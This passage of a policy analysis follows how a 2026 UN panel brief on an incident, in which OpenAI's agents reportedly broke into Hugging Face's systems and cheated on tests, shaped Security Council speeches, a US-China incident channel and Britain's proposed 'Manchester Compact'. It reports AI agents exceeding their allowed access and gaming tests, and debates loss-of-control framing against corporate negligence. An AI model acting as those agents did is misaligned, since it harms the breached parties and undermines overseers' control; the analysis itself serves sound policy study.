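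The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The evidence dilemma remains, though there is now an actual case to discuss.

The brief builds on the panel's July report, which stated that "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported. That warning came three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and hardly any government acted on it. The brief repeated the warning, this time naming a company and a victim. It also reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but did not recommend any of these practices.

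The panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security" because a local failure can spread across borders, a finding that seems well suited to the diplomats arriving that week. The Security Council is responsible for collective security, although the panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI.

### The Security Council meets

Two days later, on 23 September, France used its presidency of the Council to hold a high-level briefing on AI and international security, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The speakers were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that had been the victim. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the briefing the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly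 capable AI.

Bengio went much further than the panel had. He said in his speech that frontier AI "should be licensed like other critical technologies", naming medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and deploy, and carry liability insurance. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. On Monday the panel had described such practices as options, and on Wednesday Bengio, its co-chair, recommended specific ones to the Council. The text he published didn't mention the brief or the panel, which suggests that he was speaking for himself, but news reports introduced him as the panel's co-chair.

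The company heads supported much of this. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast, accurate incident reporting. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what a model can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

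Governments mostly kept to the positions they already held.

- France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. Barrot compared AI to the atom, which the world had also had to regulate.
- Britain's new foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20, the group of major economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. He wanted a single set of global standards.
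- The United States rejected new global governance. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming technological cliques and called on countries to promote open-source models. This is China's own approach, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story, pointed out.
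- Russia agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide how, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua.

The session was a briefing, so it is evidence of what governments were willing to say rather than what they would agree to.

The previous year, Bengio got a hearing at the Council without an incident. The Council had already held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency, and in December 2024, under that of the United States, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea then organised an open debate for 24 September 2025, and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Bengio as a speaker. Kratsios represented the United States at that debate too, and he rejected international control of AI, according to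 *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

In 2026 the Council had a narrower subject, and two leading AI companies sent their chief executives to ask for rules. The American answer was almost the same. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports, in Turkish, that Kratsios told the Council the United States entirely rejected any "globalist" system for controlling superintelligence. An incident involving an American company had changed who was asking for controls, but the United States, the government best placed to impose them, had not changed its position.

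### What officials cited

British ministers have been the most explicit about their reasons. On 7 September, Narayan updated Parliament on rapidly advancing capabilities, "a series of recent incidents" and the government's response. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had reported the incidents. So the incidents prompted this statement, and the institute supplied the science.

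At the Security Council, Miliband said that technology leaders were telling governments "in stark terms" that they could not prevent a disaster by themselves, and that "We cannot ignore them because they are right." News agencies quoted no minister referring to the panel's brief, which had come out two days earlier. Agencies prefer vivid lines to citations, so some delegates may have mentioned it in their full speeches. But Miliband based his main argument on the warnings of technology leaders, who had the most to lose from regulation, when he could have cited the panel's 40 independent experts, whom his own government had voted to appoint.

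That choice is understandable, because Altman asked for controls two months after his company's agents had broken into someone else's systems. The same request from an independent scientist would have been less surprising.

The AI Safety Newsletter reported that members of the US Congress also reacted to the event, demanding urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat.

The most concrete result was the channel between the United States and China. On Sunday 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The UN panel released its brief the next day, so the brief cannot have prompted the proposal. By 26 September, both governments had agreed to set up a communication mechanism and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China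 and the US agree*, 2026). Bessent spoke about transparency between the two leading AI powers, and in the Associated Press accounts neither side mentioned Hugging Face or any report. Still, the timing is probably not a coincidence, since the two governments began discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents in the same summer as the Hugging Face incident.

This counts as a new process, the fourth rung on the ladder of uptake. It came from two governments that disagree about nearly everything else in AI governance, including whether the UN should have a role. It also fits the panel's finding that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, but the two officials had just watched a company take days to explain what its agents had done and could have reached that conclusion on their own.

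The number of UN speeches mentioning AI is weaker evidence. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Most of that growth probably had other causes, since ChatGPT, economic competition and the summits all fall within the same four years. The count also includes both speakers worried about rogue agents and speakers who wanted more computing power.

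### A corporate failure or a loss of control?

Two weeks after the brief appeared, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. OpenAI's system, they write, "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce the rules weakly. For them, the useful questions are who built and deployed the system, and why they did not secure it properly.

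Tucker and his co-writers also dislike the panel's language. The panel wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group, and compared part of the agents' written reasoning to a pattern in human psychology. The critics argue that such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the input, so nobody should read motives into it. The panel had noted that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but the critics think it did not keep to that note.

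Part of this dispute is about words. If OpenAI built a system that broke into another company, and OpenAI did not want it to, that mismatch is roughly what the panel means by misalignment. Both descriptions can be true of the same event. The panel itself listed overlooked security first among the lessons.

The disagreement about remedies is more serious. The panel mentioned civil liability, under which victims can sue for damages, as one established way to make companies pay for unsafe activity. But it said courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care and how to handle losses too large for one firm. The critics think liability for misconduct is enough reason to act, without relying on a disputed story about catastrophe. They have a strong argument in the Hugging Face case, because the victim is identifiable and everyone knows whose agents were responsible.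 The panel's doubts carry more weight for the accidents it worries about most, which might harm millions of people or bankrupt the company responsible before anyone was paid.

Bengio partly answered the critics in his own speech to the Security Council, though they were writing about the panel's text. He said companies "must be held accountable" and should have to carry insurance, which is close to what the critics want. He also acknowledged the suspicion that companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour.

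Their complaint about opacity is harder to answer from what the panel has published. They ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief. According to the press release, the UN secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. That addresses outside interference, but it does not explain how 40 members with very different specialities settled on a case so close to their co-chair's research. The reason may be simple, since this was the most discussed AI incident of the year and world leaders were about to meet, but the panel could have explained that in a sentence.

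If ministers see the breach as corporate negligence, they will send it to courts, prosecutors and data protection authorities, but if they see it as an early case of losing control of AI, they will look at licensing, limits on development and agreements with China. Whoever decides between these explanations therefore directly shapes the policy agenda.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has gone furthest with the second interpretation. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations must agree on one core principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Miliband had promised something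 similar in September.

This cannot be traced to the UN panel or any other single source. The panel had discussed incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all asked for some version of the same things, and the companies' frameworks and California's law had dealt with disclosure even earlier.

Burnham's stated reason for the plan was that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. This is much closer to the warnings about self-improving AI that Amodei and other company leaders had been giving since the summer, and to what Bengio had said at the launch of the July report, than to the Hugging Face incident or the brief. At Hugging Face, agents cheated on tests and broke into computers, while the brief concentrates on agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. The incident probably made the plan more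 urgent, but the fear behind the plan came from elsewhere.

The compact is only a proposal, and the United States will probably resist it. Britain has also put off binding rules at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

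### Do reports supply the interpretation?

In Kingdon's model, an incident can open a policy window, but officials must then quickly find an explanation and a remedy, and they tend to use what specialists have already prepared. On this view, reports matter even when no one cites them, because they determine what kind of problem an incident appears to be.

There is some support for the idea that reports help governments respond to incidents. The Bletchley Declaration and every edition of the International AI Safety Report included the idea that AI might escape human control, so ministers in 2026 already had a way to describe what the agents had done. Without that background, more of them might have seen the incident as an embarrassing security lapse at a software company. The UN panel's July report also helped, because the panel's members had already reviewed the research and could write about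 a new event in two months.

The September brief is a poor example, however. Tucker and his co-writers say that people had "widely framed" the incident as a sign of uncontrollable AI before the panel adopted the same premise. If so, the panel confirmed an interpretation that was already popular. Earlier reports may have helped to make it popular, but so did OpenAI's researchers, METR, journalists and decades of films. Barrot, for example, compared the state of AI to the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

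Evidence that officials took their explanation from the companies would count against the idea that reports supply governments' interpretation of incidents, and Miliband's speech points that way. So would evidence that governments responded in line with what they already wanted, whatever scientists told them. The American, Chinese and Russian speeches fit that pattern fairly well. An equally strong response to a future incident of a kind no expert group had written about would also count against the idea, because it would suggest that governments can manage without a prepared explanation.

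Specific wording would be better evidence that the brief influenced governments. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, and it argued that governments should now pay attention to agents as well as the models underneath them. Neither idea is unique to the panel, but the quoted phrase is distinctive enough to trace. If it appears in a draft of the Manchester Compact, or in the common understandings that governments negotiate for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, there will be a good case that the brief shaped the text. If the drafters ask only for disclosure and outside checks, the case will be weaker, because they could have taken both ideas from Altman.
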